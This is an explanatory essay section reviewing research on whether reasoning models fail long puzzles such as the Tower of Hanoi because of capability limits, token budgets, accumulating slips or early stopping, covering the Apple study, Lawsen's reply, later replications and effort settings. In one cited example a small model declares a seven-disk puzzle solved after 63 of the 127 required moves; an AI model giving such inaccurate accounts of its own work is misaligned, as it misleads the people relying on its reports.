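In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to pass work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. They often settled on one agent within a few rounds and never reconsidered, even when it was the worse one. The study describes this as a missing capability. Everitt and colleagues might call similar behaviour a lack of goal-directedness, but they would first need to see the same models explore properly in a subtask. Arghal and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they hid parts of their grids. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a newer and more powerful model than the one they mainly studied, repeatedly retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already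 seen. Arghal and colleagues suspect that models have had too little training on such problems.

Some newer models write more on the problems they fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the length of right and wrong answers from 25 models on a set of reasoning problems, excluding answers that had been cut short. Only two models wrote less when they were wrong. GPT-5 averaged 11,856 tokens for a wrong answer and 6,370 for a right one, so giving up early does not generally explain its failures. But the problems it got wrong were probably harder and may have needed even more reasoning.

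## Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

GPT-5 wrote more on the problems it failed, but in June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that earlier reasoning models wrote less reasoning as puzzles became too hard. These models solved small puzzles and failed larger ones completely. The researchers attributed the failures to limits in the models, while a critic replied that the models could do the puzzles but had too little room to write out the answers.

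### Why each disk doubles the work

Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move, all the others must be off it and off the peg it is going to. They must therefore be stacked on the one remaining peg, and getting them there is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. The largest disk then takes at least one move, and the others have to move again to end up on top of it. If *M(n)* is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks,

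*M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.*

A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. The method fits into a few lines, but carrying it out for ten disks means making 1,023 moves without a mistake.

### The Apple experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answer without long reasoning. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A program checked every move and failed any solution with an illegal one, but accepted solutions that were longer than necessary.

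With five disks, Claude almost always succeeded when it reasoned first. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Reasoning let the models solve puzzles with more disks, but they still failed as the number increased further. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. The models then wrote less, although most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

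### Lawsen's comment

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen's clearest example was another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers counted the models' answers in those cases as failures.

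Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles, but replied that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. This may have been a weakness of those models. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025), and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of crossings work.

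Lawsen argued that models stop partway through the Tower of Hanoi because the full answer is long. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

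A correct program is good evidence that a model can produce the method, but weaker evidence that it can carry the method out, since the computer running the program makes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are probably in the training data. But they also found that giving models the method in the prompt did not help, which fits Lawsen's view as well as theirs, because a model that already knows the method gains nothing from being told it.

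They tried to answer this by supplying a method for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. This did not help either, but the method was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the models still had to search for a solution.

### How many disks fit

We can use Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move to calculate how much of the 64,000-token budget each solution needs.

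| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The move list for 12 disks fits within the token limit, with about 23,000 tokens left for reasoning, but the list for 13 does not. Even the 12-disk list fits only if the model writes it once. The Apple prompt included an instruction to give the complete list whenever the model explored a solution in its reasoning, and writing it there and again in the answer would take 81,900 tokens.

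The budget therefore made it impossible to pass with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those results. The budget does not explain failure at eight disks, where even two complete lists use only 8 per cent of it. An early version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models repeat the whole list after every move, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Others pointed out that models do not do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon.

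### Mistakes within the first fifty moves

The models' lists contained wrong moves, so stopping too soon cannot be the only reason they failed. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, after about 500 tokens of the list, and around move 100 with ten disks. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model working without long reasoning, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. After 63 moves, its output stated that the puzzle was solved, although solving it takes 127.

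Two replications also suggest that the output limit is not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. The models never reached that limit, but their performance still collapsed. However, the study ran each test only once. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

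Small, random slips could produce such a collapse. Adding a disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice and making one extra move, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at one size would succeed about 64 per cent of the time at the next, then 41, 17 and 3 per cent. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was no more likely to get any single move wrong.

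*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistakes falls below half. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has a horizon of 693. The first model would probably solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to six disks, and the second with up to nine.

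*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that memorised answers would not help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if slips accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation, that models fail because they pick tokens partly at random. They made R1 always pick the most probable token, and it still collapsed, at eight disks. But this removes only the randomness in picking tokens, so the model will still make a wrong move every time that move is the most probable one.

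However, a constant rate of slips does not fit all the Apple results. A model that slips about once in 45 moves would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Claude also tended to go wrong earlier with 12 disks than with ten. This suggests that individual moves get harder as the stack grows.

### One move at a time

If slips are the problem, asking for each move several times and taking a vote should help. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing them only the current position. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each step wrong at most 8 per cent of the time. At an 8 per cent error rate, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of making 40 moves without a mistake.

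Suppose we keep asking the model for each move until one answer is five votes ahead of its rival. If the answers are independent, an 8 per cent error rate falls to about one in 200,000, and the chance of getting through all 4,095 moves for 12 disks rises to 98 per cent. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting of this kind in 2025 to solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each step was evidently within the model's ability, but ordinary software kept track of the position and counted the votes, so the result does not show that the model could have written the whole solution in one go.

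Voting works less well in Checker Jumping. On a few steps in the larger puzzles, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes only made the wrong move more likely to be chosen. Stanovich and West drew the same distinction between a momentary lapse and a limit that causes the same difficulty every time. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead at the difficult steps, and it solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. Asking for single moves had failed beyond 11. Some of the apparent limit therefore came from how they had divided up the task.

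Dividing the task does not always help. Su and colleagues also let models make one move at a time and see the result, but kept the full history of moves in the prompt. The models collapsed with fewer disks than before and often got stuck in loops. The setup did not use voting, and the long history may have led the models to repeat themselves.

### Three ways to run out of tokens

"The model ran out of tokens" can mean that it reached a cap set by the tester, filled its context window, or stopped writing while it still had room.

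A token cap set by the tester is a circumstance, like the locked piano. The tester can find out whether the cap matters by raising it and changing nothing else. If a model fails with 13 disks under a 64,000-token cap but succeeds under a 100,000-token cap, the lower cap was a situational defeater.

The context window is the most text a model can work with at once, including the prompt, its reasoning and its answer. It is built into the system and so is part of its capacity, and raising the tester's cap above it has no effect. A larger window might help, and so might restarting from the current position before the window fills up. If the model succeeded after such a restart when a higher cap had made no difference, that would suggest the window was the obstacle. But a model may also do worse with long text well before its window is full, which Everitt and colleagues had to check for in their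 block experiments.

A model that stops before reaching its output limit may have learned in training to keep its answers short. This is closest to a lack of motivation. The tester can tell the model to write out every move, however long the list gets, or raise its reasoning effort. If it then produces a correct list, it had the capacity all along, like the pianist who plays at full strength for a higher fee. Lawsen's request for a program did not test this, because it removed the need for a long list.

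The drop in reasoning tokens on the hardest puzzles may look like giving up. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in Gemini and took it as a sign that the model implicitly recognised when a puzzle was beyond it. The Apple results may have a more ordinary explanation. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles models often give the answer without first listing the moves in their reasoning, which would shorten the reasoning even if they had not given up.

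Greater persistence did not ensure success. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the copies kept using many tokens on hard puzzles but began to struggle at only four disks. Their moves were mostly legal, but they shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

### Later models

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones in the dispute. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including several newer ones, on nine kinds of puzzle. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it did best overall, solving about 80 per cent of all the puzzles.

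Context window size does not explain this pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 has a window of about 164,000 tokens, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5 Pro and a million for Qwen Plus, which also failed. Larger windows add little in this puzzle because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer. At 10 tokens a move, 400,000 tokens are enough for 15 disks and a million are enough for 16.

A limit set by the testers or a tendency to stop early may still have contributed to the failures. Utsho and colleagues recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable answer within its budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder puzzles. They also report that longer reasoning did not reliably produce correct answers to the harder puzzles.

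### Turning up the effort

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which changes how much they write before answering. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), raising it never reduced a model's average number of reasoning tokens. But similarly labelled settings produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. At their highest settings, GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 tokens per trial and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076.

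The setting lets a tester increase a model's effort without changing the model or the task. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), going from low to high effort raised GPT-5 mini's share of best moves in noughts and crosses from 76 to 92 per cent and used five times as many tokens. At low effort, the model was not making full use of what it could do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that higher effort raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 54 to 69 per cent on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but did not significantly help on the easiest third.

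The largest gains may come from allowing a model to reason at all. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with reasoning turned off, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. Turning reasoning off is more like taking away someone's pencil and paper than making her less motivated, so the gain from 12 to 85 is little evidence about motivation. The Claude models in the same test solved between two and six mazes at every setting, which suggests that low effort was not why they solved so few.

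More reasoning effort can also stop helping. *FrontierCS* (2025) found that GPT-5 Thinking's score on open-ended programming problems fell from 15.3 at medium effort to 12.6 at high. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising the effort from low to high helped five models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its success rate fell from 13.5 to 3 per cent because it got caught in repetitive reasoning that used up its steps, and it reached the limit in 92 per cent of its failed rounds. To find out whether the extra reasoning was useless or only too slow, a tester would have to repeat the test with more steps.
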